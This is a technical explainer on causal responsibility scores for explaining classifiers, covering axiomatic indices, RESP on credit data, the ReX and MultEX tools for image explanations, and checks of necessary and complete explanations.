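A more technical complaint is that all these responsibility scores depend on a single smallest set and ignore how many such sets there are. In the toy image, C belongs to both causes, {A, C} and {B, C}, and A belongs to only one, but each scores 1/2. A pixel that could combine with any of a thousand others to produce the label would score no higher than a pixel that could do so with only one.

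*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to turn the list of an input's abductive explanations into scores.

- The **responsibility index** of a feature is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. This is the same formula as for sufficient responsibility, with a stricter kind of explanation.
- The **Holler–Packel index** is the number of explanations that contain the feature.
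- The **Deegan–Packel index** also adds up the explanations that contain the feature, but an explanation of size s adds only 1/s.

One example is a loan system that accepts an applicant who is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all of these conditions, the explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only {age, purpose} can't tell that the credit score mattered, or that it would have been enough on its own. The responsibility index shows this by giving age and purpose 1/2 each, and credit score and bank balance 1 each. The Deegan–Packel index gives the same values, while the Holler–Packel index gives all four features 1.

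To separate all three, add a patch E to the toy image, showing the bird's other foot, and let the wing be convincing with either foot. The sufficient sets are now {C}, {A, B} and {A, E}:

| Patch | Responsibility index | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wing) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B (foot) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| C (head) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 |
| D (sky) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
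| E (other foot) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The responsibility index gives the wing the same value as each foot, although the wing is more useful. The two counting indices rank the wing above the feet, but the Holler–Packel index also ranks it above the head, even though the head is sufficient on its own and the wing isn't. The Deegan–Packel index ranks the head and the wing equally. Only the Shapley value gives the order most people would probably expect, with the head first, then the wing, then the feet.

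### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one with a certain list of properties. The responsibility index is the only one that satisfies these five:

- **Null feature:** a feature in no explanation scores 0.
- **Symmetry:** reordering the features doesn't change their scores.
- **Unit efficiency:** a feature whose only explanation is itself scores 1.
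- **Contraction:** if we merge several features into one, and each of them appears in some explanation, the merged feature scores no more than they did in total. The two are equal if the merged features were the smallest explanation for each of them.
- **Minimum size monotonicity:** the smaller a feature's smallest explanation, the higher (or at least no lower) its score.

Contraction can be checked on the original four patches. Merging the wing and the foot gives one patch that is enough by itself, so it scores 1, which equals the sum of their separate scores, 1/2 + 1/2. Merging the wing and the head also gives a score of 1, which is less than the sum of theirs, 1/2 + 1.

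This theorem does not answer the complaint about smallest sets, because it assumes minimum size monotonicity, which implies that two features whose smallest explanations are the same size must get the same score, however many other explanations either of them has. Anyone who thinks the number of explanations matters will reject that property. The counting indices satisfy a different monotonicity property, under which extra explanations can never lower a feature's score, and this leads to different uniqueness theorems. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) also proves uniqueness for the responsibility and Holler–Packel indices. Its Holler–Packel theorem covers monotone functions, in which adding a feature never removes the outcome, but image classifiers are not monotone under masking.

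Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy null feature, symmetry and the counting form of monotonicity and always have scores that add up to 1. If {C} is the only explanation, every other feature scores 0, so C must score 1. If a second patch, F, also becomes sufficient by itself, C's score must still be 1 because the explanations containing C haven't changed. By the same argument, F must score 1, which makes the total 2. The Shapley value avoids this because C's share can fall when an explanation that doesn't contain C appears.

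### A test with a biased classifier

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers built to hide their bias. The method comes from Slack and colleagues, who noticed that LIME and SHAP query a model on many artificial inputs. Their classifier checks whether an input looks like real data, then uses a sensitive feature such as race if it does and features unrelated to race if it doesn't. Most of the outputs that LIME and SHAP collect therefore look fair.

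One dataset was Compas, which has records and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In the version aimed at LIME, with two harmless features, the share of defendants for whom each feature came first was:

| Method | Race first | One harmless feature first | The other harmless feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Responsibility index | 92% | 60% | 60% |
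| Holler–Packel | 85% | 16% | 16% |
| Deegan–Packel | 85% | 16% | 16% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because features with equal scores share a rank. In the version aimed at SHAP, race ranked first for 42% of defendants under SHAP, 95% under the responsibility index and 87% under the other two indices. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with gender as the sensitive feature, all three indices always ranked gender first and LIME never did.

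Biradar and colleagues conclude that their indices are more robust than LIME and SHAP, and on these classifiers they clearly are. But the table also supports the complaint about smallest sets. The responsibility index ranked race first most often, but it also ranked each harmless feature first for 60% of defendants, so race must often have tied with a feature that rarely decided the outcome. The counting indices missed race a little more often but produced far fewer false alarms. An auditor who wants to know which feature to worry about might well prefer them.

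Computing the degree of responsibility this way requires finding every abductive explanation for each input, which is feasible for small tabular data but not for photographs.

### RESP and credit decisions

Features in a table usually have more than two values, which creates another problem. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a bank that has refused Alice a loan. Among millions of past customers, the clerk finds one who got a loan and was identical to Alice except that he was born in Luxembourg. Alice's birthplace is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, but it is a poor explanation, because almost any other birthplace would also have led to a refusal.

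They solve this by averaging over the values a feature could have had. Let the output L be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. The COUNTER score of a feature is the actual output minus the average output when we redraw that feature from the population and keep the other features fixed. Few people in the population were born in Luxembourg, so place of birth gets a COUNTER score close to 0.

If no single change helps, the search moves on to contingencies. Suppose Alice is 30 and would still be refused with no recent credit inquiries, but would get the loan with no recent inquiries if she were 35. Her inquiries are then an actual cause, with age as the contingency. The RESP score of a feature is

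(L after the contingency − average L when we then redraw the feature) / (1 + size of the contingency)

The contingency alone must not change the refusal. Bertossi and colleagues use the smallest contingency with a nonzero score. If several contingencies change the same features, they choose the values that give the highest score. On the toy image, with each patch visible half the time, A, B and C each get (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4 and D gets 0, which is the same ranking as for responsibility. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example in which one feature changes the label by itself and gets a RESP score of 1, while another needs a contingency of one feature and gets 1/2.

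RESP takes account of how many values would make a difference, but it still ignores how many contingencies would. Oddly, because it stops at the smallest contingency, a feature can also lose nearly all of its score by having one more way of changing the decision. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has a value of some feature that would reverse Alice's decision without any other change. The feature gets a score of 0.0001 and the search stops there. If that rare value didn't exist, the search would go on to contingencies of one feature, where the score could be almost 1/2.

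Bertossi and colleagues tried RESP on data from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features for each of 10,459 people. They trained a small two-layer model to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. It classified 1,020 people in the test set as bad risks. They allowed contingencies of at most one feature, and RESP found no explanation within that limit for 101 of the 1,020.

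They compared the rest with an explanation method that other researchers had designed for this kind of model. That method uses the network's internal workings to pick the features that contribute most to the person's risk score. Both methods most often ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry (not counting the past week) first. But an external risk estimate was RESP's second most common top feature, and the other method never ranked it first.

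Bertossi and colleagues examined why the two methods disagreed about one person with a predicted risk of 0.61. The other method ranked two features about late payments first because of the group they belonged to. Changing either feature alone couldn't reverse the decision, since all its possible values added a similar amount to the risk. Changing the external estimate from 61 to 81 did reverse it. This example is convincing because anyone with the model can make the change and check the result. The overall comparison is harder to interpret, because Bertossi and colleagues count agreement with the other method in RESP's favour and explain the main disagreement as a fault in the other method. The comparison therefore couldn't easily have gone against RESP.

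Choosing the population is another difficulty. If we can compare an applicant only with people in the dataset, we will hardly ever find someone who differs in just one or two features. With 10,000 records and 30 features of ten values each, a bound proved by Bertossi and colleagues implies that a randomly chosen applicant has at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having any explanation with a contingency of eight features or fewer. (They print a figure ten times smaller, which looks like an arithmetic error.) They therefore compute RESP as though the features were statistically independent, which allows combinations that no real person has. They compute SHAP from the actual records, so differences between the two scores may come partly from the different populations.

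### The cost of an exact score

Responsibility is hard to compute exactly, even with binary variables. The standard method is a binary search for the size of the smallest set that works. The first step checks whether any set of at most half the possible size works, and each later step halves the remaining range. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 16 checks are enough, but each check covers an enormous number of sets and is NP-complete in general. Chockler and colleagues prove that sufficient responsibility is in the same complexity class, so the independence of pixels doesn't help. The general problem is harder still when variables have more than two values, and blame requires a separate calculation for every situation the agent considers possible.

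Shapley values are no easier to compute. Bertossi and colleagues show that computing them exactly when features are independent is at least as hard as counting the inputs that make a logical formula true, even for very simple formulas.

Bertossi and colleagues limited the size of the sets for the credit data, which works for 23 features. But the 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and each pair would need a separate run of the network to test. Tools for images can therefore only approximate these scores. ReX does this by testing a few large regions before smaller ones.

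## Ranking image regions by responsibility

Checking whether a set of variables is a cause under the 2015 version means checking that some change to the set removes the outcome (AC2) and that no smaller set would do (AC3). The AC2 question is in the class NP because anyone can verify a "yes" quickly by making the change and looking at the result. For AC3, a smaller set that works is short evidence for a "no", which puts the question in the class co-NP. A problem that combines an NP question with a co-NP question belongs to a class called DP. Halpern proved that checking a cause is DP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in DP. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly.

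In the two-layer pixel model, a single run of the network shows whether a set of pixels is enough for the label, so only minimality is hard to check. Chockler and colleagues prove in the 2026 ReX paper that checking an explanation is co-NP-complete. They count each run of the network as one step, so the difficulty comes from the number of runs.

Their proof starts from an old problem, whether a logical formula F with n variables can ever be true. Take an image with n patches, one for each variable, and build a classifier that returns the label when exactly one of these holds:

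- F is true, reading "visible" as true and "masked" as false
- all n patches are visible

If F can never be true, only the complete image gets the label, so it is a minimal sufficient set. Conversely, suppose the complete image is a minimal sufficient set. It gets the label, so F must be false when everything is visible. No smaller set gets the label, so F is false in every other case too. A fast method for checking explanations would therefore give a fast method for recognising formulas that are never true, and no such method is known.

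This classifier is very erratic. The problem is much easier if revealing more pixels never removes the label, because we can then check that a set of 1,000 pixels is minimal by hiding each one in turn, which takes 1,000 runs. Without that guarantee, a smaller set may work even though removing any single pixel fails, so there are 2^1000 subsets to consider. Kelly and Chockler's "eft" showed that real classifiers lack this guarantee.

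Computing the degree of sufficient responsibility is FP^NP[log n]-complete. The F means that the answer is a number instead of yes or no. The rest of the name describes the binary search from the last section, which takes about log n steps, each of which solves an NP problem.

### How ReX ranks the pixels

ReX therefore gives up on exact scores. With its default settings it works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
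2. Reveal the rectangles in every combination, mask the rest, and run the network on each result. Four rectangles have 15 combinations, but one of them is the whole image, whose label we already know, so 14 runs are enough.
3. Score each rectangle for responsibility, using the combinations that kept the original label.
4. Cut the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score.
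5. Divide each rectangle's score equally among its pixels.
6. Start again with a new random cut, 20 times in all, and average the results. This gives the responsibility map.
7. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels from the top of the ranking downwards until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

Step 7 comes from DeepCover. The ranking by responsibility comes from the 2021 tool for partly hidden objects, which ReX's developers call DC-Causal in their list of papers.

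In the toy image, we can take the four patches as the four rectangles. Ten of the 15 combinations give "bird": all eight that contain C, plus {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Cutting up all ten would take a lot of computation, so by default ReX continues only with the smallest combination that kept the label. If the patches are the same size, that combination is C alone, the head. ReX then looks for the important part of the head and doesn't examine the wing and foot any further until the next random start.

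Sometimes the smallest combination consists of two rectangles that preserve the label only together. ReX therefore keeps one fully visible while it refines the other, then swaps them. If it masked one, the label would disappear no matter which parts of the other stayed visible. The fully visible rectangle gets no additional responsibility while the other is being refined.

A cut can also fail to locate the important pixels. If they are in the middle of the image, where the four rectangles meet, each rectangle holds a quarter of them and all four get the same score. ReX discards such a cut and tries another.

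The approach assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. This is plausible for photographs, since the pixels of an eye or a tyre are next to each other. Chockler and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when important pixels sit alone among unimportant ones, especially in adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network. They say they haven't seen this happen in practice. A label that depended on pixels scattered over the whole image would also be a problem, because nearly every cut would leave the four rectangles tied.

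The worked example is the photograph of the bus with a person in front of it. After one random start, the responsibility map shows roughly the right areas but is crude, and the edges of the rectangles determine its shape. With more starts, two separate peaks appear, one on each side of the person. After 100 starts, the peak at the rear tyre is clearly higher, but the other is still there, so a search of the map can also find the explanation around the front tyre.

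Step 5 divides each rectangle's score by its number of pixels, so a rectangle of 1,000 pixels with a score of 1 gives each pixel 0.001, while a rectangle of 10 pixels with a score of 1/2 gives each pixel 0.05. This helps the ranking because it favours small areas that are enough for the label. But it also means that a pixel's value on the map isn't its sufficient responsibility, which is defined as one divided by the size of an explanation, so only the order of the pixels has a clear use.

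### The number of runs

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of runs is at most proportional to

2^s × n × N

where s is the number of rectangles in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of random starts. With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, this comes to about 16 million. That is a lot, but it grows in proportion to the size of the image, whereas the number of possible sets doubles with every extra pixel.

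The bound allows for cutting every part of the image down to single pixels, but in practice ReX does far less. In a ReX tutorial, ten random starts on a photograph of a ladybird used 1,106 masked images, of which 343 kept the label and 763 lost it. Each start therefore used about 110 images, or roughly eight cuts with 14 runs each. Seven even cuts would reduce 50,176 pixels to about three, so each start must have followed close to a single path down to the smallest size. The ten starts took just over two minutes without a graphics card.

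This run used the tool's default masking value, 0. Because the tutorial first rescales the colours, 0 represents an average colour, a medium grey, rather than black. Users can choose other values, such as the minimum or mean of the image.

The bound limits only the number of runs. Chockler and colleagues describe their explanations as sufficient and "very close to minimal on real images". An explanation is certain to be sufficient because step 7 adds pixels until the network returns the label, but it may not be minimal, because step 7 never removes a pixel that a later one makes unnecessary.

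Explanations of the same ladybird photograph can vary widely in size. The one in the tutorial covers 0.28% of the image, or 140 pixels, while the one on the front page of ReX's documentation, also with a ResNet50, covers 0.04%, or 20 pixels. The two runs probably differed in their settings as well as by chance, since the tutorial used ten random starts and the default is 20. Both sets may be minimal, since a minimal set doesn't have to be the smallest, but the 140 pixels shouldn't be read as the only evidence for "ladybird".

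### Which score does it use?

Step 3 is ambiguous because the 2026 paper describes two different scores. The definition of sufficient responsibility counts the visible regions in the smallest sufficient set, whereas Algorithm 1, the printed procedure for computing the score, counts masked regions. Among the masked images that leave a given region visible and keep the label, the algorithm finds the one with the fewest masked regions, k, and returns 1/(k + 1) for that region.

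As printed, this procedure can't distinguish the bird's head from the sky. When every patch is visible, the label is "bird", so k = 0 and all four patches score 1. Excluding the untouched image still gives all four the same score, 1/2, because each patch can stay visible while one other patch is hidden without changing the label.

The text below the procedure adds a condition that the pseudocode leaves out, namely that masking the region as well must change the label. With this condition, the score is the 2004 degree of responsibility for the photograph's own label. On the toy image, the three readings give:

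| Reading | A (wing) | B (foot) | C (head) | D (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 as printed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm 1 with the added condition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Definition of sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The choice affects the explanation. Under the definition, the head ranks highest, so step 7 reveals it first and stops with {C}. If the wing, foot and head tie, the result depends on how the program breaks the tie. If it orders them at random, step 7 returns {C} a third of the time, {A, B} a third of the time, and otherwise {A, C} or {B, C}, each of which includes an unnecessary patch.

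An example in the paper suggests that Chockler and colleagues intend the definition. They describe two regions that give the label only together and assign each a responsibility of 0.5, which fits the definition because the smallest sufficient set has two members. Algorithm 1 with the added condition would assign each region a responsibility of 1, because masking either one from the full image removes the label.

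The software documentation weakly supports the same reading. The page on ReX's *resp_maps* module lists a "responsibility" function that takes one masked image, and describes updating the maps with all the "passing" images, those that kept the label. One passing image is enough to count the visible regions, but not to determine what happens when one of those regions is also masked. The page gives no formula, so the question remains open.

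### Comparison with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers: ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. They used four sets of photographs:

- a small version of ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 labels
- Pascal VOC2012 and ECSSD, which come with outlines of the objects drawn by people
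- Photobombing, their own set with added patches

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE are black-box tools, like ReX. RISE averages the results of many random masks. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals and highlights areas that matter in the last convolutional layer. The remaining four also use gradients or internal layers.

The other tools return heat maps or lists of scores, not minimal sufficient sets. To compare sizes, Chockler and colleagues therefore applied ReX's step 7 to every tool's ranking. They also computed insertion scores, which measure how quickly the network's confidence in the label rises as pixels from the top of the ranking appear on a blank background. They divided each score by the confidence for the original image, so a score can exceed 1 if part of the image gets a higher confidence than the whole. For the ImageNet photographs, the averages for ReX and four of the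 others were:

| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNeXt | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ViT | Insertion, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

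ReX has the smallest explanations in every column and on the other three sets of photographs. The sizes of its explanations also vary less from image to image. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points for ReX and 8.4 for Grad-CAM.

The size comparison favours ReX, because step 7 tests every tool on the task ReX was built for. LIME gives all the pixels in a patch the same score, so their order in step 7 is arbitrary. A ranking made for another purpose, such as showing which pixels raise the confidence slightly, may serve that purpose well and still produce a large sufficient set. For anyone who wants a small sufficient set, though, the comparison supports starting from ReX's ranking. Grad-CAM comes fairly close to ReX on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, although it makes only one backward pass through the network. Its poor result on the ViT is less informative, since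 a vision transformer has no convolutional layer near its output for Grad-CAM to use.

Chockler and colleagues write that ReX outperforms the other black-box tools on standard quality measures. Their tables contain some exceptions:

- On the ViT, LIME has higher insertion scores than ReX for ImageNet, VOC and Photobombing.
- On ConvNeXt with Photobombing, LIME (0.86) and Grad-CAM (0.86) are slightly ahead of ReX (0.85).
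- On ResNet50 with ECSSD, 62% of ReX's explanation lies inside the outline of the object, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM and 65% for LIME. On ConvNeXt, ReX comes fourth.

Several gradient-based tools also have better deletion scores, a measure that Chockler and colleagues reject.

They respond to the ECSSD result by arguing that ReX's explanations are smaller, so fewer of their pixels lie outside the object in absolute terms. Multiplying the averages for ResNet50 supports this, since about 1.6% of the image is in ReX's explanation but outside the object, compared with 2.8% for Grad-CAM. On VOC, 64% of ReX's explanation lies inside the outline, twice the share for any of the other tools. It isn't obvious why ReX is so far ahead on VOC but slightly behind on ECSSD.

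ReX does well on Photobombing, where a good explanation should avoid the added patch. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lies outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

On the same server with a graphics card, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a ranking, RISE took about 10, and Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. Step 7 takes longer when the ranking is poor, because more pixels must be revealed before the label returns. Including this step, ReX took about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM about 4. Both are probably fast enough for a doctor or engineer examining individual images.

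The evaluation compares the tools only with one another. It cannot measure how far each one falls short of the smallest sufficient set, because nobody can compute that set for a photograph.

### More than one explanation

Step 7 returns a single set of pixels even when the map has several peaks. Chockler and colleagues found four separate peaks in the map for a photograph of a starfish, and each yielded an explanation. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presented MultEX, a tool that searches systematically for multiple explanations. The work appeared at ECAI, a European AI conference, in 2025.

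An image can have a huge number of explanations. Each is a minimal set of pixels, so none can contain another, and Sperner's theorem limits the number of such sets to the number of ways to choose half of the pixels. For four patches the limit is six, which is reached by a classifier that needs any two patches to be visible. For a photograph the limit is enormous, so the user has to say how many explanations to look for and how much they may overlap.

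MultEX computes the responsibility map as ReX does and then replaces step 7 with a search:

1. Place a circular "searchlight" at a random position and reveal only the pixels under it.
2. If the network doesn't return the original label, enlarge the circle a few times.
3. If that fails too, go back to the original size and move towards an area with higher average responsibility.
4. Once the circle contains enough for the label, apply step 7 inside it to remove unnecessary pixels.
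5. Repeat with other searchlights, then keep the largest group of explanations that respects the limit on overlap.

The search deliberately stops at local peaks instead of looking for the highest one, because each peak may correspond to a different explanation.

Chockler and colleagues tested MultEX on a ResNet50 and allowed no overlap between explanations. The ImageNet photographs gave these results:

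| Explanations found | Photographs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 333 |
| 2 | 688 |
| 3 | 1,048 |
| 4 | 974 |
| 5 | 571 |
| 6 | 246 |
| 7 or more | 63 |

Of the 3,923 photographs, 92% had at least two separate sets of pixels that were each enough for the label. This is good evidence that overdetermination is normal in photographs, not just in toy examples. It also means that we may learn little about an image from a single explanation.

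Many of these sets get the label with low confidence, though. When Chockler and colleagues required each set to get at least 90% of the original image's confidence, the share of photographs with more than one explanation fell to 48%. SAG, an earlier tool that searches combinations of squares on a 7 × 7 grid, found more than one explanation in 30% of the photographs at a similar threshold. But SAG found five or more explanations in 84 photographs, compared with 31 for MultEX.

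The comparison is not exact, because the two tools define an explanation differently. SAG accepts a region if the network's confidence in the original label is high enough, even when another label ranks higher, whereas MultEX requires the original label to rank first. This difference hardly matters at the 90% threshold, where the original label ranked first for 94% of SAG's explanations for ImageNet. With a threshold of almost zero, it ranked first for only 2%. MultEX's explanations covered about 8% of the image on average and SAG's about 14%. MultEX took 15 seconds per image, compared with 10 for SAG.

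The most useful result may come from one photograph of a tennis player, which ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the explanations that MultEX found include part of the racket. A third shows part of the player's shorts, which the network labels "racket" with a confidence of 0.25, slightly above the roughly 0.23 for the other two. Anyone who saw only one of the first two would conclude that the classifier recognises rackets. The third suggests that it also relies on what tennis players wear, which could cause errors on other photographs.

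Having many explanations can also lower a pixel's degree of responsibility, though it doesn't lower sufficient responsibility in this way. In the ReX tutorial, the search found groups of six non-overlapping explanations in a photograph of a peacock. If revealing pixels never removed the label, every cause of "peacock" under the 2015 version would need at least one pixel from each of the six, so no pixel's degree of responsibility for the label could be higher than 1/6.

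### Tables, scans and other data

The seven steps require an input that the program can divide into parts, a masking value, and a classifier to run. The input need not be a photograph. According to its package description, ReX also works on tabular and 3D data, and the page on its *responsibility* module lists a mode for spectra. In each case the program cuts a region into four neighbouring pieces.

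*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) introduces B-ReX, a variant of ReX for tabular data. Like ReX, it refines its search step by step, but it explains classifiers that compute a logical formula. With formulas, one can sometimes compute the exact responsibility and see how close a tool comes to it, a comparison that is missing for photographs.

The exact value is easy to compute when each variable appears only once in the formula, as in the toy rule "C or (A and B)". To make an "or" false, we have to make both sides false, so we add the changes each side needs. To make an "and" false, we only have to make one side false, so we take the smaller number of changes. For the wing, we must hide C (one change) and make "A and B" false by hiding A (one more). The total is two, so A's responsibility is 1/2, as before. The calculation goes through the formula once, so the time it takes is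 proportional to the formula's length. This method doesn't work when a variable appears twice, because a single change then affects both places. A neural network has no such formula, so good results for B-ReX would be encouraging for ReX but wouldn't show how close ReX comes to the exact score on a photograph.

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to three-dimensional brain images in *3D ReX*. They tested it on a model that detects strokes and used the responsibility maps to locate the features relevant to stroke in the brain. Efficient search matters more in 3D, since a cube with 224 points along each side has about 11.2 million points, 224 times as many as a 224 × 224 image.

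The MultEX paper defends treating pixels as independent but says that the same assumption is not true of tabular or spectral data, where it "might lead to inaccurate results". In a spectrum, for example, one substance can produce several peaks, so masking only one of them may create a spectrum that no real sample could have. The program will still return a set of features that is sufficient for the classifier's label, but as with Beckers's loan applicant, that set may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the sample.

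An object detector draws many boxes on one picture and labels each of them, so each box needs its own explanation. A single heat map for all the boxes on a picture of a shelf of wine bottles would be a red blur. Chockler and colleagues plan to adapt ReX to detectors in self-driving cars, which they say will require new algorithms that work in nearly real time. The current version takes 6 seconds per image, which is much too slow.

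## Checking an explanation

ReX's explanations are sets of pixels chosen to get the same label on a blank background as the whole photograph. But the rest of the photograph might also be enough for the label, and the network might be far less confident when it sees only the explanation. Adding a few more pixels or using a different masking value might also change the result. Most of these checks take only a few more runs of the network each.

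### Hiding the explanation

The most obvious check is to mask only the pixels in the explanation and run the network again. If the label changes, it depended on at least some of those pixels. If it doesn't, the rest of the photograph is enough to keep the label.

Both sufficient explanations of the toy image fail this check. The network still labels the image "bird" from the wing and foot when the head is hidden, and from the head when the wing and foot are hidden. Most explanations of real photographs would probably fail too, since MultEX found at least two separate sufficient sets in 92% of the photographs it searched. An explanation that fails can still be correct, but it doesn't mean that the network would have chosen another label without those pixels.

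Kelly and Chockler turn the check into a definition. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking, with the rest of the photograph visible, changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. For the toy image with all four patches visible:

| Kind of explanation | Condition | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | the set alone gives "bird" | {C} and {A, B} |
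| Necessary | hiding the set removes "bird" | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| Complete | both | {A, C} and {B, C} |

The necessary explanations are the causes of the photograph's label under the 2015 version of the definition. So this check helps explain why the photograph itself got its label, which a sufficient explanation doesn't answer. The necessary and complete explanations coincide here, but they can differ. If a classifier needed all four patches, each patch alone would be a necessary explanation, but only the four together would be a complete one.

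To find a complete explanation, Kelly and Chockler go down ReX's ranking until both conditions hold. They tried this on a ResNet50, a MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) and a Swin-T (a vision transformer), using about 4,000 ImageNet photographs as well as Pascal VOC and ECSSD. The search took about 6 seconds per image on the ResNet50 and the MobileNet, and 16 on the Swin-T.

They also recorded the label the network gave each masked image. ImageNet's labels form a tree, in which any two labels are at most 24 steps apart. The new label was usually fairly close to the old one, and the pattern was similar for all three networks. In one photograph, hiding the muzzle changed the ResNet50's answer from "colobus" to "guenon", another kind of monkey, which suggests that the muzzle helped the network distinguish between the two.

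If masking changes a label to one with a very different meaning, the original label may have been wrong. The MobileNet wrongly labelled one of the VOC photographs "ox", with low confidence, and switched to "moped" after the masking. Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain this odd change.

Complete explanations also did better in a practical test. In their 2026 work on altered medical scans, Kelly and colleagues took pixel values from either the sufficient or the complete explanation of a similar scan. The version with complete explanations changed the most labels while staying close to the original scan. However, they report that no scan in their two datasets had more than one explanation, so the advantage may not hold for ordinary photographs.

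### Checking the confidence

A network can give the sufficient explanation the same label as the whole image but with much less confidence, and anyone who sees only the label won't notice. For the washbasin, confidence was 0.6 for the whole image and 0.04 for the sufficient explanation. With 1,000 possible labels, the top label can have a confidence barely above 0.001, so 0.04 is enough if every other label scores lower.

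One remedy is to set a minimum confidence. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses *sufficient input subsets*, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the confidence in a label above a threshold fixed in advance. Kelly and Chockler set the threshold relative to the model's confidence on the original image. A complete explanation is δ-complete if the confidence, when everything else is masked, is at least δ times the original confidence. With δ = 0.5, the washbasin's explanation would need a confidence of at least 0.3.

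A 1-complete explanation must have the *same* confidence as the original image, which in the experiments meant agreement to four decimal places. The name is confusing, because setting δ = 1 only requires the confidence to be at least as high. The washbasin shows the difference:

| Part of the photograph | Confidence in "washbasin" |
|---|---|
| whole image | 0.6 |
| sufficient explanation | 0.04 |
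| δ-complete explanation | 0.757 |
| 1-complete explanation | 0.6 |

The δ-complete explanation gets a higher confidence than the whole photograph, and masking it changes the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler have to add more of the photograph, which they call the adjustment pixels. The explanation and adjustment pixels together cover 82% of the image. The network also labels the adjustment pixels "washbasin" when given them alone, even though they lower its confidence when added to the explanation.

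An explanation that covers 82% of the image seems of little use to a user. The figure may also be larger than necessary, because the search adds pixels from the bottom of the ranking and stops when the confidence matches. The adjustment pixels are more useful as a sign that parts of the photograph counted against the label.

With δ = 1, the ResNet50 had the smallest complete explanations of the three networks. The ResNet50 and the Swin-T needed far fewer pixels than the MobileNet for a sufficient explanation, but the MobileNet needed the fewest adjustment pixels. Lowering δ to 0.5 made the complete explanations smaller and the adjustment sets larger. The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on the user's choice of δ, and comparing sizes makes sense only for the same δ.

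### Adding pixels back

A classifier is monotonic if, once a set of pixels is enough for a label, showing it more of the same photograph never changes that label. The ResNet50 isn't monotonic, because its label for the ladybug changed to "eft" when a few more of the photograph's pixels were restored.

Kelly and Chockler give the number of added pixels as 10 in the caption and 20 in the text, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which is right. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, since even 20 pixels are only 0.04% of a 224 × 224 image.

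This also affects how we read the necessity check. Kelly and Chockler prove that for a monotonic classifier, every sufficient explanation shares at least one pixel with every necessary explanation. Suppose a sufficient set S and a necessary set N had no pixels in common:

1. Mask N and leave everything else visible. Because N is necessary, the label changes.
2. S is still fully visible. S alone gives the label, and in a monotonic classifier the other visible pixels can't remove it.
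3. So the label both changes and stays the same, which is a contradiction. ∎

Step 2 fails without monotonicity, as in the version of the toy classifier that returns "kite" whenever the sky is visible and the wing is hidden. The head alone gives "bird", so {C} is a sufficient explanation. But hiding the wing in the full image gives "kite", so {A} is a necessary explanation, even though the head is still visible. A user who ran both searches might think one of them had gone wrong, but both results are correct.

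ReX doesn't detect this kind of instability, because it stops at the first set of pixels that restores the label. We can test for it by keeping the explanation visible, revealing random selections of the remaining pixels and counting how often the label changes. If the label stays the same in all of 300 random selections, we can be about 95% confident that it would change in fewer than 1% of selections drawn the same way. Scattered pixels and whole rectangles may well give different results, so it's worth trying both. The test can't prove that an explanation is stable, because there are far too many selections to try.

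### What the masking value does

All these checks show the network altered images, but it was trained mostly on whole photographs. When ReX tests a typical explanation on the ResNet50, about 97% of the image is a single flat colour. The network still has to choose a label, and its choice may depend partly on that colour or on the edges between it and the visible pixels.

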